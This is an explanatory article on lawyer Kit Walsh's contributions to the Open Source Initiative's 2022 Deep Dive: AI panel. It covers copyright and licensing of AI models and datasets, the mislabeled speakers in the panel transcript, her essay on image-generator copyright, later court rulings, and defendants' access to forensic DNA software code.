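# Kit Walsh in the Open Source Initiative's Deep Dive: AI series

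## What was Deep Dive: AI, and what part did Kit Walsh play?

Deep Dive: AI was a public inquiry into what "open source" could mean for machine learning. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition and approves software licences against it, began the inquiry in the summer of 2022 and ran it through podcasts, panels, webinars and reports. It led to the Open Source AI Definition, which OSI published in October 2024. Kit Walsh, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American non-profit that litigates and campaigns for civil liberties in digital technology, spoke on the 13 October 2022 panel about how society could keep control of AI systems. Much of the discussion was about whether copyright licences, which open source had relied on for decades, could help do this.

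### Licences, copyright and the trained model

Whoever writes a program normally owns the copyright in it from the moment of writing, and with some exceptions nobody else may copy, change or distribute it without the owner's permission. An open source licence gives everyone permission in advance to use the program for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. Because the owner's right is exclusive, the owner can attach conditions to this permission, and a user who ignores them risks an infringement claim. The best-known condition is copyleft, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms.

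In *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?*, the Open Source Initiative's transcript of Kit Walsh's panel, Stefano Maffulli, OSI's executive director at the time, recounted how software came under copyright. Early programs simply came out of research labs. Then IBM, if he remembered rightly, decided to apply copyright to them, American courts tested the
idea in the 1980s, and copyleft emerged as a "hack on copyright". Luis Villa, another panellist, added that nearly every country has joined the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. He likes to describe it to programmers as a platform, because its common rules let one licence work more or less everywhere.

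A machine-learning system has more parts than an ordinary program. Its developers write code, much of which describes how to learn, and run it on training data such as text, images or records. At each step, the code adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to bring the output a little closer to the desired one. When training ends, the weights determine what the model outputs for a given input. A developer can distribute them without the data or the training code.

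The Open Source Definition fits AI models badly. Its second point requires source code in the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program. This is easy to apply to ordinary software, because programmers prefer to modify the readable text rather than the machine code compiled from it. A model's weights aren't compiled from readable text in this way. A developer can alter a model by training it further from the existing weights or by retraining it from scratch on the data, and these methods require different materials. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, nobody had a clear answer to what the preferred form for an AI system was when OSI set out.

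The legal position also differs between code, weights and training data. The code raises no new problem because it is ordinary software. The weights are the product of a calculation, and Maffulli (2022), in *Defining an open source AI for the greater good*, warned that copyright might not cover models at all, and wondered whether it should. If it does not, breaking the licence infringes no copyright, and a copyleft clause has no copyright to rely on. Training data, by contrast, can be subject to many restrictions. Developers scrape much of it from the web, where material is under many different licences and may include private information about people who never consented to its use. Villa pointed out that rules on data also differ between the United States, the European Union, Japan and Mexico, with no shared international basis like the one the Berne Convention provides for copyright.

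### Why OSI began the series, and how it ran

In an interview for Datanami's *Rethinking Open for AI* (2023), Maffulli traced the idea to the announcement of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that generates program code. Maffulli said it "suddenly dawned" that new copyright issues were coming, and after reading more about neural networks, came to think that the field was producing new kinds of artefact that would need new laws and frameworks. GitHub became one of the sponsors of the series.

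Copyright was only one of the Open Source Initiative's reasons for the series. On the launch page, *Deep Dive Artificial Intelligence*, OSI noted that algorithms were already deciding who stayed in jail and who got credit to buy a house, and that regulators were rushing to define policies. It doubted that open source code alone would let anyone inspect or replicate such systems. Maffulli wrote in a 2022 article that users who find a bug in open source software know whom to blame, where to report it and how to fix it, but that there was no similar process for an error or bias in an AI system.

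Mo Zhou, a machine-learning researcher and volunteer developer for Debian, the free operating system, had raised the blurring of code and data on a Debian mailing list several years before OSI took up the issue, and had drafted a policy on it. In Debian's *Brief update about software freedom and artificial intelligence* (2023), Zhou wrote that OSI had "formally realized" the issue only in the previous year.

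OSI planned the event in three stages, which it named Fathoms. Fathom I was a podcast, which started in the summer of 2022. Pamela Chestek, an open source lawyer who chaired OSI's licence committee, opened it with an episode on copyright. The dated list of posts in the Open Source Initiative's *Deep Dive* archive shows the next four appearing weekly, from 23 August to 13 September:

- Alek Tarkowski of the Open Future Foundation, on black boxes and regulation;
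- Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research collective EleutherAI, on independent groups that build their own models;
- David Gray Widder, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, on the ethics of software engineers;
- Zhou, on why Debian would not distribute AI models any time soon.

A bonus episode with Bruce Draper of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, followed in February 2023.

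Fathom II consisted of four online panels, free and open to the public. In a press release on 4 October, the Open Source Initiative (2022) announced panels on business for 11 October, society for the 13th, law for the 18th and academia for the 20th. The speakers came from companies such as Hugging Face and IBM, from the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington, and from the Wikimedia and Mozilla foundations. The transcripts record discussions held some weeks before ChatGPT came out, but after that summer's release of two openly available models, the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

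Fathom III was a report of about twenty pages on what came out of the podcasts and panels. OSI had promised it for the last quarter of 2022 and delivered it in February 2023. Its main lesson was that software licensing alone could not cover AI systems. A second round of talks was held as webinars between 26 September and 12 October 2023. *Deep Dive* (2024), OSI's report on the webinars, gives 17 sessions and 34 speakers, while OSI's later history of the whole process gives 18 webinars and 37 experts.

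Kit Walsh was one of the Deep Dive: AI panellists in October 2022. Her only contribution to the series was a conversation of about an hour and a half with three other panellists and a host. She was not a guest on the podcast or a speaker in the 2023 webinars.

### Kit Walsh and the society panel

Walsh was a senior staff attorney at EFF in 2022. Maffulli introduced her as assistant director as well, and Bixby (2022) repeated that title in *Recap*, a summary of the panel for the software company Tidelift. But EFF's staff page from December 2022 lists only "senior staff attorney". Before joining EFF, she litigated patent, trademark and copyright cases at a private firm and led the civil liberties and patent work of the Cyberlaw Clinic at Harvard. She has a degree in neuroscience from MIT, where she studied brain-computer interfaces.

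She also led EFF's working group on AI and algorithmic justice, which was more relevant to the panel. Maffulli mentioned her recent work on the right of criminal defendants to challenge black-box algorithms, and on the public's rights when government agencies adopt algorithmic tools to help decide on benefits such as housing and medical care. Both topics concern people who are affected by a system but have neither sought nor received a licence from its maker.

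She is now Director of AI and Access-to-Knowledge Legal Projects, according to *Kit Walsh*, her current EFF staff profile. The profile lists AI among her fields of work, which the 2022 version did not, although she was already leading the working group then.

Maffulli hosted the panel of 13 October. The other three panellists were also lawyers:

- Luis Villa, co-founder and general counsel of Tidelift, a former developer who had worked for Mozilla and Wikimedia and had served on OSI's board.
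- Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, AI counsel at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for others to download. He was one of the drafters of the OpenRAIL licences, which belong to the family of Responsible AI Licences (RAIL): they permit the sharing of a model but forbid listed uses.
- Kat Walsh, general counsel of Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the standard licences for sharing text, images and other works. She had co-written version 4 of those licences and had sat on the boards of Wikimedia and the Free Software Foundation.

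All three had helped to write licences, while Kit Walsh came to the subject through litigation. She said on the panel that a court cannot pass a new law, so she has to tie each case to a right that somebody already has.

Maffulli asked the group how AI differs from earlier tools, including dangerous ones such as firearms and nuclear power; how society as a whole can keep control of AI systems and balance the powers of states and large corporations; and how collaboration could help produce better systems sooner. The group soon departed from that order and turned to regulation, because the European Union was debating its draft AI Act and the White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the week before. They then discussed licences and what they can enforce, vendors who sell secret software to the justice system, and the licensing of datasets. At the end, Maffulli asked each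 speaker to name one thing from the open source world that should carry over to AI.

### The fault in the transcript

OSI published the transcript on 3 November 2022. It appears to have been produced by speech-recognition software, with errors such as "trade seeker" for trade secret and "burn convention" for Berne Convention. In Kit Walsh's first answer, it has her demanding an "irrational explanation" of government decisions where she plainly meant a rational one. Readers can easily correct these errors, but the speaker labels are a more serious problem because they confuse Kit Walsh with Kat Walsh in several places. The wrong labels are still on the page, which OSI last modified in May 2025.

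The misattribution starts in Kit Walsh's answer to the opening question. Her first two paragraphs are labeled with her name, but the third, which continues her point about due process, is labeled with Kat Walsh's. It cannot be Kat Walsh's, because the speaker finishes by saying "I'm curious to hear what Kat and Carlos have to say". The mislabeled paragraph contains Kit Walsh's first remark on copyright in models.

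After that, the speaker labels match the content for most of the session. For example, the answer to Villa's question about EFF's position appears under Kit Walsh's name, and an account of Creative Commons' practice appears under Kat Walsh's. Villa then brings up companies that lie to sell sentencing tools to courts ("lie through my teeth", as he imagines their salesmen putting it) and asks to hear from Kit. The two names are swapped from Kit's reply to the end of the transcript.

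| Remark | Printed label | Actual speaker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors use trade secrecy to keep defendants from inspecting forensic software | Kat | Kit | Villa had just called on Kit; the speaker says "I'm a litigator" and describes defendants' cases |
| Openness to inspection should be the price of entry | Kit | Kat | The speaker refers to "what Kit was describing" |
| One exposed flaw helps to persuade other courts | Kat | Kit | It continues the account of the litigation |
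| Openness is necessary but will not solve everything | Kit | Kat | Maffulli had just apologised to "Cut" for interrupting |
| Creative Commons regards data as outside copyright | Kit | Kat | The speaker says "our licenses" |
| A contract could restrict the use of a dataset | Kat | Kit | The speaker mentions her own photographs on Flickr, as Kit did in her first answer |
| Fair use would probably have defeated a licence term against face recognition | Kit | Kat | The speaker says "we" of work that Creative Commons did |
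| AI could open up art and programming to more people | Kit | Kat | OSI's report of February 2023 credits Kat Walsh with closing words from this passage |
| Early rulers reacted to the printing press by restricting access to it | Kat | Kit | The speaker credits "Cat" with an earlier warning about regulation |

The evidence is strong because much of it comes from the speakers, who name each other or speak for their employers. It is weakest for the short remarks, which can be attributed only by following the conversation. Maffulli announced a recording along with the transcript in *Want more AI?*, OSI's newsletter after the panels, and listening to it would establish who spoke any line still in doubt.

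Because of the swap, a reader who searches the page for Kit Walsh's name would find an EFF lawyer speaking for Creative Commons on the status of data, and would miss nearly everything she said about the courts.

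## What did Kit Walsh argue about copyright in AI models and training data?

Whether anyone owns copyright in an AI model's weights, and so can enforce a licence on them, is a separate question from whether the weights contain copies of the training data. If they do contain copies, the photographers or publishers whose work went into the model may have a claim against its developer, and perhaps against anyone who distributes it. A court could find that a model contains infringing copies and still hold that its developer owns no copyright in it.

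On the October 2022 panel, Kit Walsh spoke briefly and only about ownership. She discussed copies nearly six months later, in an essay for EFF about image generators.

### Licences on models

Kit Walsh said that copyright works differently in machine learning than in free software because some of the things a developer might want to license "might not have any copyright in them". She said this leaves a "toothless situation where a license might not be the right approach". She mentioned the data, the model and the tool, but did not mention weights or specify which of these she thought copyright did not cover. The remark ends her answer to Maffulli's opening question, in a paragraph that the Open Source Initiative's transcript prints under Kat Walsh's name.

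A developer can enforce a licence's conditions through copyright only if copyright covers the licensed material. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on condition that nobody uses them in policing, and a police supplier uses them for that anyway. If copyright covers the weights, the developer can sue for infringement. If it doesn't, anyone may copy them, and the developer needs another claim, such as breach of a contract that the supplier accepted before downloading.

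Even where copyright exists, Kit Walsh thought people expected too much of licences. She described a licence as an "area of certainty" within which users can build on a work knowing that the person who granted the licence cannot hold them liable. Users outside that area may still be acting lawfully, because a use that doesn't infringe needs no licence. When people asked why she didn't add a term to her own work barring fascists from using it, she replied that a fascist who gave the work a completely new message would probably be making fair use of it, whatever the licence said. She noted that fair use is an American doctrine, so the same term might have more force in another country.

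Finally, Walsh argued that somebody who wants to "mess with democracy", or to do something illegal for other reasons, may not care about infringing copyright as well. She still considered licences "absolutely worth doing", partly because an author can use one to tell users what he or she wants. She objected to the belief that releasing a work on certain terms makes it impossible to use in any other way.

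Villa agreed about individual bad actors, but pointed out that licence terms are most effective against large organisations with legal departments. Governments and big companies do many of the things that people want to regulate in AI, and "their lawyers actually do read the things". This is a good answer to the worry that people will ignore a licence, but it is weaker when no copyright backs the licence, since a lawyer who reads the terms can also work out that they don't bind the client. Uncertainty may still favour the developer, because a cautious legal department may obey a doubtful term rather than pay to test it in court.

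Muñoz Ferrandis defended licences on different grounds. He had helped draft a RAIL licence for BigScience, the research collaboration that developed the language model BLOOM. BigScience's members wanted to share the model openly but worried about its technical limits and possible misuse, and they found no existing licence that met both concerns. He conceded that use restrictions are hard to interpret and enforce, and that a licensor cannot control everyone downstream. But he thought it would be a gain if the terms prevented "some very minimal percentage of misuses", whether by deterring some users or because a developer managed to enforce them in particular cases.

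Later he went further and suggested that copyright hardly mattered. A model developer, he said, adopts a licence as a "social institution" without asking whether copyright supports it. The most popular licence for models at Hugging Face was Apache 2.0, a software licence, and OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2 and its speech recogniser Whisper under the MIT licence, also written for software. He had even seen datasets under version 3 of the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence for programs. These examples are good evidence that developers attach licences out of habit, but weaker evidence that users obey restrictions, because Apache and MIT impose very few.

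Muñoz Ferrandis also thought public law could make such restrictions worthwhile. A Czech proposal of July 2022 for the EU's AI Act would exempt a general-purpose system from the duties for high-risk systems if its developer prohibited high-risk uses in the documentation. He estimated that complying with those duties could cost tens or hundreds of thousands, so developers would have a financial reason to choose a RAIL licence or write similar terms. Maffulli was uneasy about this. Early free software developers knew that their programs could end up in weapons but still permitted every use, because they thought restrictions would slow computer science for little benefit. He asked whether AI researchers had considered that drawback. Muñoz Ferrandis returned to the incentives in the Act without answering the question.

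Kat Walsh was more sceptical than Kit Walsh. She had once thought that copyright licences could build social norms. By 2022 she thought that they were good for setting out economic rights, but that many people who care about norms have never read them. Creative Commons therefore gives much of its advice outside the licences. For many datasets it recommends CC0, which owners use to give up their copyright, and it separately encourages academics to say where their data came from. It also accepts limits on access to personal data. Kat Walsh and Muñoz Ferrandis agreed that norms guide much of people's behaviour, but disagreed about whether to write those norms into a legal document with copyright remedies.

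### Copyleft for datasets

A foundation assembling shared medical datasets had asked the panel whether it could offer its data under a kind of copyleft, which would require anyone who used the data to share the results on the same terms. Muñoz Ferrandis called a data licence "far more difficult to craft than a model license", because one dataset may be used to build thousands of models. Its drafter has to consider whether people will use the data for training, validation or testing, for which models, and whether anyone has tracked the data's history. Kat Walsh said that Creative Commons avoids most of these problems because it regards data as outside copyright and tells people who want to impose further terms to make a separate agreement.

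Kit Walsh explained that if one organisation has compiled a dataset and is its sole holder, it can require everyone who wants the data to sign a contract. The contract can contain whatever terms the holder likes, including a duty to share any resulting model. She said that if she wanted to limit the uses of a dataset, she would probably do it this way.

She acknowledged that contracts have drawbacks. An open licence applies to anyone who receives the work, while a contract requires every user to deal with the holder or one of a few trusted distributors. The terms might also be unenforceable in some countries. The underlying difficulty is that a contract ordinarily binds only the people who agree to it. If a laboratory signs the contract and then leaks the data, the holder can sue the laboratory, but a stranger who finds the leaked copy never agreed to the terms. Contracts also suit original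 medical records much better than pages scraped from the web, which somebody else can scrape again.

Neither method protects the people the data describes. Kit Walsh illustrated this with a photograph of herself that she had uploaded to Flickr under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its author. She had never imagined that someone might use it to train a face-recognition system for the police. She had given permission under copyright, but she "didn't waive" her privacy rights. A company that has "slurped data off the internet" cannot waive them for her either, however carefully it drafts its contract with the next user.

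Kat Walsh said that Creative Commons had faced heavy criticism over the use of Flickr photographs in face recognition, and had worked on the question with Amanda Levendowski, a law professor at Georgetown. Much of that analysis found a strong case for fair use. Walsh concluded that a licence forbidding such training would probably not have stopped it in the United States. Villa added that European copyright law allows training unless the owner opts out, but that privacy law still applies "very, very strongly" there. When a friend takes a picture, the friend normally owns the copyright, so the person in the picture has only privacy law to rely on.

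### The 2023 essay on image generators

Kit Walsh discussed what an AI model contains in *How We Think About Copyright and AI Art*, which EFF published on 3 April 2023. She was responding to two lawsuits over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Sarah Andersen and other artists claimed in a class action that the model itself was an infringing derivative work (an adaptation) of their art. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, complained that some of the model's outputs were too similar to its pictures.

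In the EFF essay, Kit Walsh first discussed downloading images for training. She thought this copying was very likely fair use, much like the copying a search engine does to build its index. She reasoned that people have a legal right to create new images that don't infringe, and that this right means little if they cannot take the steps needed to exercise it.

The artists' complaint described training as a way of compressing and storing the images. Walsh replied that Stable Diffusion holds four gigabytes of "observations" about more than five billion images. That is about 0.8 of a byte per image, while even a tiny image file takes up thousands of bytes, so the model cannot be storing copies of all its training images.

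The calculation is sound, but it gives only an average. A four-gigabyte model could hold 40,000 image files of 100 kilobytes each if it held nothing else, so the average does not rule out copies of a small number of works. Kit Walsh recognised this and left the question of whether the model stores a copy of any particular image until she discussed its outputs.

She also gave three reasons why the model is probably not a derivative work of every picture in the training set:

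- A derivative work has to be substantially similar to the original. A ten-line summary of a 15,000-line epic is not.
- Nobody owns the common devices of a genre, such as wavy lines to show shaking, or uncreative choices such as giving a cat four legs and a tail. Much of what the model stores is of this kind.
- The amount of protected expression that it takes from any one picture may be too small to count.

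Walsh thought creating the model would probably be fair use even if a court called it a derivative work, because developers use it to make new works and it consists of original analysis of the images.

For her argument about outputs, she relied on privacy research into diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion. These models can sometimes reproduce something close to a training image if that image appears many times in the data. She put the chance of reproducing a given training image at less than one in a million, even with a prompt designed to do so, and noted that developers can lower it further by removing duplicates. Based on these figures, "at most, a handful" of owners might have a claim. She thought the strongest lawsuit would come from the owner of an image that the model had reproduced. She added that a user who steers the system towards an existing work could be liable instead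 of the system's maker.

Walsh worried most that the artists' theory would harm other artists. If taking any aspect of someone's work made the result a derivative work, a person who copied the way a favourite artist draws eyes could be in legal trouble. She feared that such a rule would also leave control of image generators to powerful companies that already squeeze creators.

The essay's argument creates a problem for the medical foundation's plan, though Kit Walsh did not discuss it there. If training on copyrighted works without permission is fair use, a developer in the United States can also train on a copyleft dataset and ignore the duty to share. The argument that protects independent developers from lawsuits therefore weakens the licences they might use to make others share, so the contract Walsh suggested on the panel is the better option.

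### What courts have decided since

The artists' lawsuit, which Walsh criticized, is still going. On 12 August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the copyright claims proceed against Stability AI and three other companies. The Saveri Law Firm, which represents the artists, quotes him as writing that their main theories depend on whether the works are "contained, in some manner, in Stable Diffusion as distributed and operated". He did not think it mattered at that stage if they were there only as mathematical representations. Orrick was ruling on whether the claims were plausible, before any evidence had been tested, and he left the question of whether the model contains the works for summary judgment. That hearing has moved from November 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026), a post on a blog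 that tracks AI copyright cases. Getty's American lawsuit, which concerns more than 12 million photographs, is also continuing. In April 2026 a California judge refused to dismiss most of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

Her argument about training did well in the first American rulings on generative AI. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found, two days apart, that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books when they trained language models on them. Authors suing Anthropic argued that the training would lead to an explosion of competing works, but according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, Judge William Alsup did not regard competition from non-infringing outputs as a harm that copyright recognises. Judge Vince Chhabria, in the Meta case, took such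 harm much more seriously. He ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence of it, but wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

Alsup also drew a distinction that the essay does not, between training on books and keeping pirated copies in a library. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* notes that Anthropic had built a library of millions of books for purposes other than training. Many came from pirate sites, and the company kept some that it had decided not to train on. Alsup held that the training was fair use, as was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought, but he did not excuse the pirated library copies and ordered a trial over them. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Walsh was writing about images on the open web, so the ruling does not contradict her, but it means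 that a developer whose training is lawful can still owe a great deal of money for how it obtained the works.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first appeal court to rule on AI training, and it rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence. Ross, a legal research company, had trained a search engine for finding relevant court opinions on headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, from Westlaw, its larger rival's service. Ross argued that its use was fair because the search engine "produced only non-infringing outputs", in the words of the questions listed on ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* page. This is close to Kit Walsh's reason for defending scraping, and EFF filed a brief in support of Ross. The trial judge had found the use not transformative because Ross took the headnotes to help it develop a competing tool,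 in a passage quoted in Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

The ruling's reach is uncertain. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, and stressed that it did not involve generative AI. But copyright lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in the pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The court also held that copyright protects the headnotes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The ruling bears on Kit Walsh's argument because it means that harmless outputs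 are not always enough to make the copying behind them fair, at least when the developer is building a direct competitor.

European courts have disagreed on whether model weights contain copies. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected Getty's claim that Stability AI had brought an infringing copy into the UK by distributing Stable Diffusion there. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, reports the court's finding that the weights never contained or stored any infringing copies of Getty's photographs. This finding supports the essay less strongly than it appears to, because Getty had not argued that the weights stored copies. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the model counted as an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have been an infringement, even if it stored no pictures. Getty took that argument to the Court of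 Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Also in November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that a language model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. The same court reached a similar result in July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, a company whose software generates music. The case concerned six well-known songs, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges relied on the fact that people could extract the original songs from the model. They compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards part of the original and still counts as a copy. They also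 applied American fair use law to the training, which took place in the United States, and found that it did not excuse Suno, which had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions.

The Munich rulings are hard to reconcile with Kit Walsh's description of a model as a set of observations, but they fit the exception she made. She had predicted that the owner of a work that a model actually reproduced would have the strongest claim, and GEMA chose songs that it could show had been reproduced. Her figure of less than a byte per image is an average over the whole training set, so it cannot be used to rebut a claim about six songs.

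None of these judgments decides who, if anyone, owns a model's weights. In every case the claimant owned material used in training, and the court did not need to rule on the developer's rights in the result. Kit Walsh's essay could support either answer. If weights are observations about images, they look like facts, which copyright does not protect. But she also called the model "original analysis", and copyright can protect an analysis written by a human author. Open source lawyers were still debating the point in October 2026, when Open Source Summit Europe (2026) scheduled a panel in Prague on whether copyright-based licences suit models and weights and, if not, why they are still used.

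## What did Kit Walsh want to govern AI besides copyright licences?

On the panel, Kit Walsh talked more about governments using software to decide who goes to jail than about licences. She wanted constitutional rights and new legislation to protect the people such software affects, and thought there were some tools governments should not use at all.

### Biased data and police tools

Kit Walsh said she often hears the myth that a machine is "neutral and wise", and that officials who hand a decision to it must therefore be acting fairly. She has to explain to lawmakers that software carries the biases of its programmers, its data and the assumptions behind it. This is as true of a simple scoring formula as of machine learning. For example, if a benefits office uses a formula that counts frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud, it penalises tenants who have to move often, even though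 the formula treats every applicant alike.

Villa asked whether the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights listed high-risk uses. Kit Walsh replied that it set out general principles, which she thought was fine at that stage. She named some uses she already opposed, including police face recognition, which she called "just harmful". She didn't say that greater accuracy would change her mind.

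Walsh objected to predictive policing, and to tools that help decide whether to hold a defendant before trial, arguing that the necessary data does not exist. She said the available records describe police interactions with people, not "any underlying truth" about crime or danger. If two districts have the same amount of crime but officers patrol one twice as heavily, they will record more offences there. A model trained on those records will then recommend sending even more officers to that district, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't correct the error.

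She said this was true of "all of the data", which goes a little too far. Victims report some crimes, and courts know which released defendants failed to return for trial. But her main point still holds, because these records also measure something other than what the judge needs to know. Many victims never call the police, and a defendant who misses a hearing may be ill rather than dangerous.

Villa thought it worth asking whether humans make these decisions any better, but Kit Walsh didn't address this. A judge who relies on the same arrest records has the same bad data, although a defendant can at least ask the judge for reasons.

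### Reasons for government decisions

Due process is the constitutional guarantee that the government will follow fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty or property. Kit Walsh said that it includes a right to a rational explanation of the government's decision. This may mean the government "cannot lawfully use" some tools for certain decisions. Where a tool is allowed, she wanted transparency and a formal process before an agency adopts it, and again for each person it affects. She thought machine learning made explanation harder, because an outsider may need many different products of a system's development to work out how it reaches its conclusions.

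Kat Walsh was sceptical of rules about how a system works internally. She thought they would block good uses and encourage developers to work around them, so she preferred to regulate outcomes. Villa disagreed, citing a trial for which he had recently been called as a juror. Choosing the jury took two weeks, much of it spent asking people about their biases, because nobody can second-guess the verdict afterwards. His example supports Kit Walsh's approach to criminal justice, where there is often no known right answer to check an outcome against.

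### The DNA software cases

Kit Walsh's main example was software that analyses DNA, which she noted was algorithmic but not machine learning. If several people have touched a gun, a swab picks up a mixture of their DNA that analysts often cannot separate by hand. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding that mixture if the defendant contributed to it, divided by the probability of finding it if a random person contributed instead. A ratio of 1,000 means that the mixture is a thousand times more probable if the defendant contributed. The odds that the defendant touched the gun also depend on the other evidence, so they aren't necessarily a thousand to one.

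When a defendant asks to inspect the code, Walsh said, the vendor replies that it is a trade secret and that disclosing it would hurt sales to police laboratories. Some courts accepted this argument at first, but she said 2021 was the year "we really turned the tide", at both the federal and state levels.

She did not name the cases, but her description fits two rulings from February 2021, *State v. Pickett* and *United States v. Ellis*. EFF had filed briefs in both cases, which concerned TrueAllele, a program made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. Crime laboratories that used it could not see its source code, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021).

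New Jersey prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett and another man with firing into a crowd, killing one person and injuring a ten-year-old girl. The Associated Press (2021) reported that samples from two guns and a ski mask failed the criteria for traditional DNA analysis, but that TrueAllele linked Pickett to the mask and one of the guns. The trial judge refused to let his lawyers see the code. On 3 February the state's appeal court ruled that an independent expert could examine it before the hearing on whether to admit the evidence (Cyberlaw Clinic, *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case*, 2021), but the court did not make the code public.

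In *Ellis*, the computer scientists Heimdahl and Matthews (2020) told a federal court in Pennsylvania that TrueAllele was a "black box" whose result could convict an innocent person (*Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews*). On 26 February 2021 Judge Donetta Ambrose ordered disclosure of the code to the defence under a protective order, which bars the recipients from passing it on. She explained that the DNA evidence was central to the case and that she found *Pickett* persuasive, though not binding (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, *Memorandum Order*, 2021). EFF described this as the first federal ruling on the issue.

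Kit Walsh summed up the principle as a right to confront the evidence against you, which includes inspecting the software that produced it. *Brief of Electronic Frontier Foundation and ACLU of Pennsylvania as Amici Curiae* (2020) had relied on both due process and the Confrontation Clause, which gives defendants the right to face the witnesses against them. Ambrose's order quotes *Pickett* on due process and fairness but does not mention confrontation, so it settles less than Walsh's summary suggests.

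Kit Walsh saw reading the code as only a first step. If an expert finds a flaw, a court can disqualify the program, and defendants elsewhere can cite the finding. Campaigners can also use it to argue for transparency and public participation before an agency adopts another such tool. She mentioned software used by New York City's Office of the Chief Medical Examiner, with a hidden function that "might be sending people to jail improperly". According to EFF, a defence team found an undisclosed function in this software, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), that could skew results against a defendant, and ProPublica journalists later persuaded the court to release the code to the public.

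Villa added that this kind of secrecy didn't depend on machine learning. He recalled lawsuits over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, in which only certain expert witnesses could see the braking software. He said its quality horrified them.

Some courts, however, have refused to require disclosure of TrueAllele's code. New York's highest court did so in April 2022, six months before the panel. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, did the same in March 2026 in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*. Police had found a gun in a bag that also contained Anderson's ID, and TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion that his DNA was on the gun.

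The judges reasoned that the reliability of scientific evidence depends partly on whether the other side can test the method, and they thought Anderson's lawyers could. The lawyers had the algorithm, a computer running TrueAllele, about 27,000 other DNA profiles and a log of changes to the code. Cybergenetics had also run the samples through five other programs, which gave similar ratios. The government cited 42 validation studies, in which researchers typically test the software on mixtures whose contributors they know.

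Such studies are good evidence of how often a program errs in general. They are weaker evidence that it is free of faults that appear only in unusual cases, and a defendant's case may be one of those. Only eight of the 42 studies had been peer-reviewed, and the government's expert had helped write seven of the eight.

After *Anderson*, defendants may still have other ways to get the code. The judges said that the test for admitting expert evidence "is not a criminal discovery device" and pointed to other rules that require prosecutors to share material. *Ellis* arose from a subpoena, so its reasoning could still help a defendant who subpoenas the code. But no higher court endorsed that reasoning, because the case ended in a guilty plea, according to a footnote in FindLaw's copy of *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*.

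The same footnote shows a problem with Kit Walsh's hope that one inspection would help the next defendant. An expert who had examined the code in *Ellis* testified for Anderson but named no specific fault from that review. The judges counted this against Anderson, and noted that he had not asked for relief from the *Ellis* protective order to present any fault. Such an order keeps an expert from freely using findings from one case in another, so it is hard to tell whether the expert's silence means that the code was sound.

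Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports that judges have admitted TrueAllele evidence more than fifty times after a challenge, and that higher courts have upheld its reliability in all nine appeals. These figures don't measure how often defendants obtained the code, since a court can order disclosure and still admit the evidence.

### Proposed Rule 707

Kit Walsh said that new regulation could also deal with secret forensic software. Federal rulemakers have been working on a related gap in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires judges to check that an expert's methods are reliable but doesn't clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert. For example, a witness who only ran the software might present a face-recognition match. The proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to the machine's output in such cases.

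The proposal was open for comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and on 7 May 2026 the committee responsible for it decided not to recommend it yet. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported that most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Its redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof.

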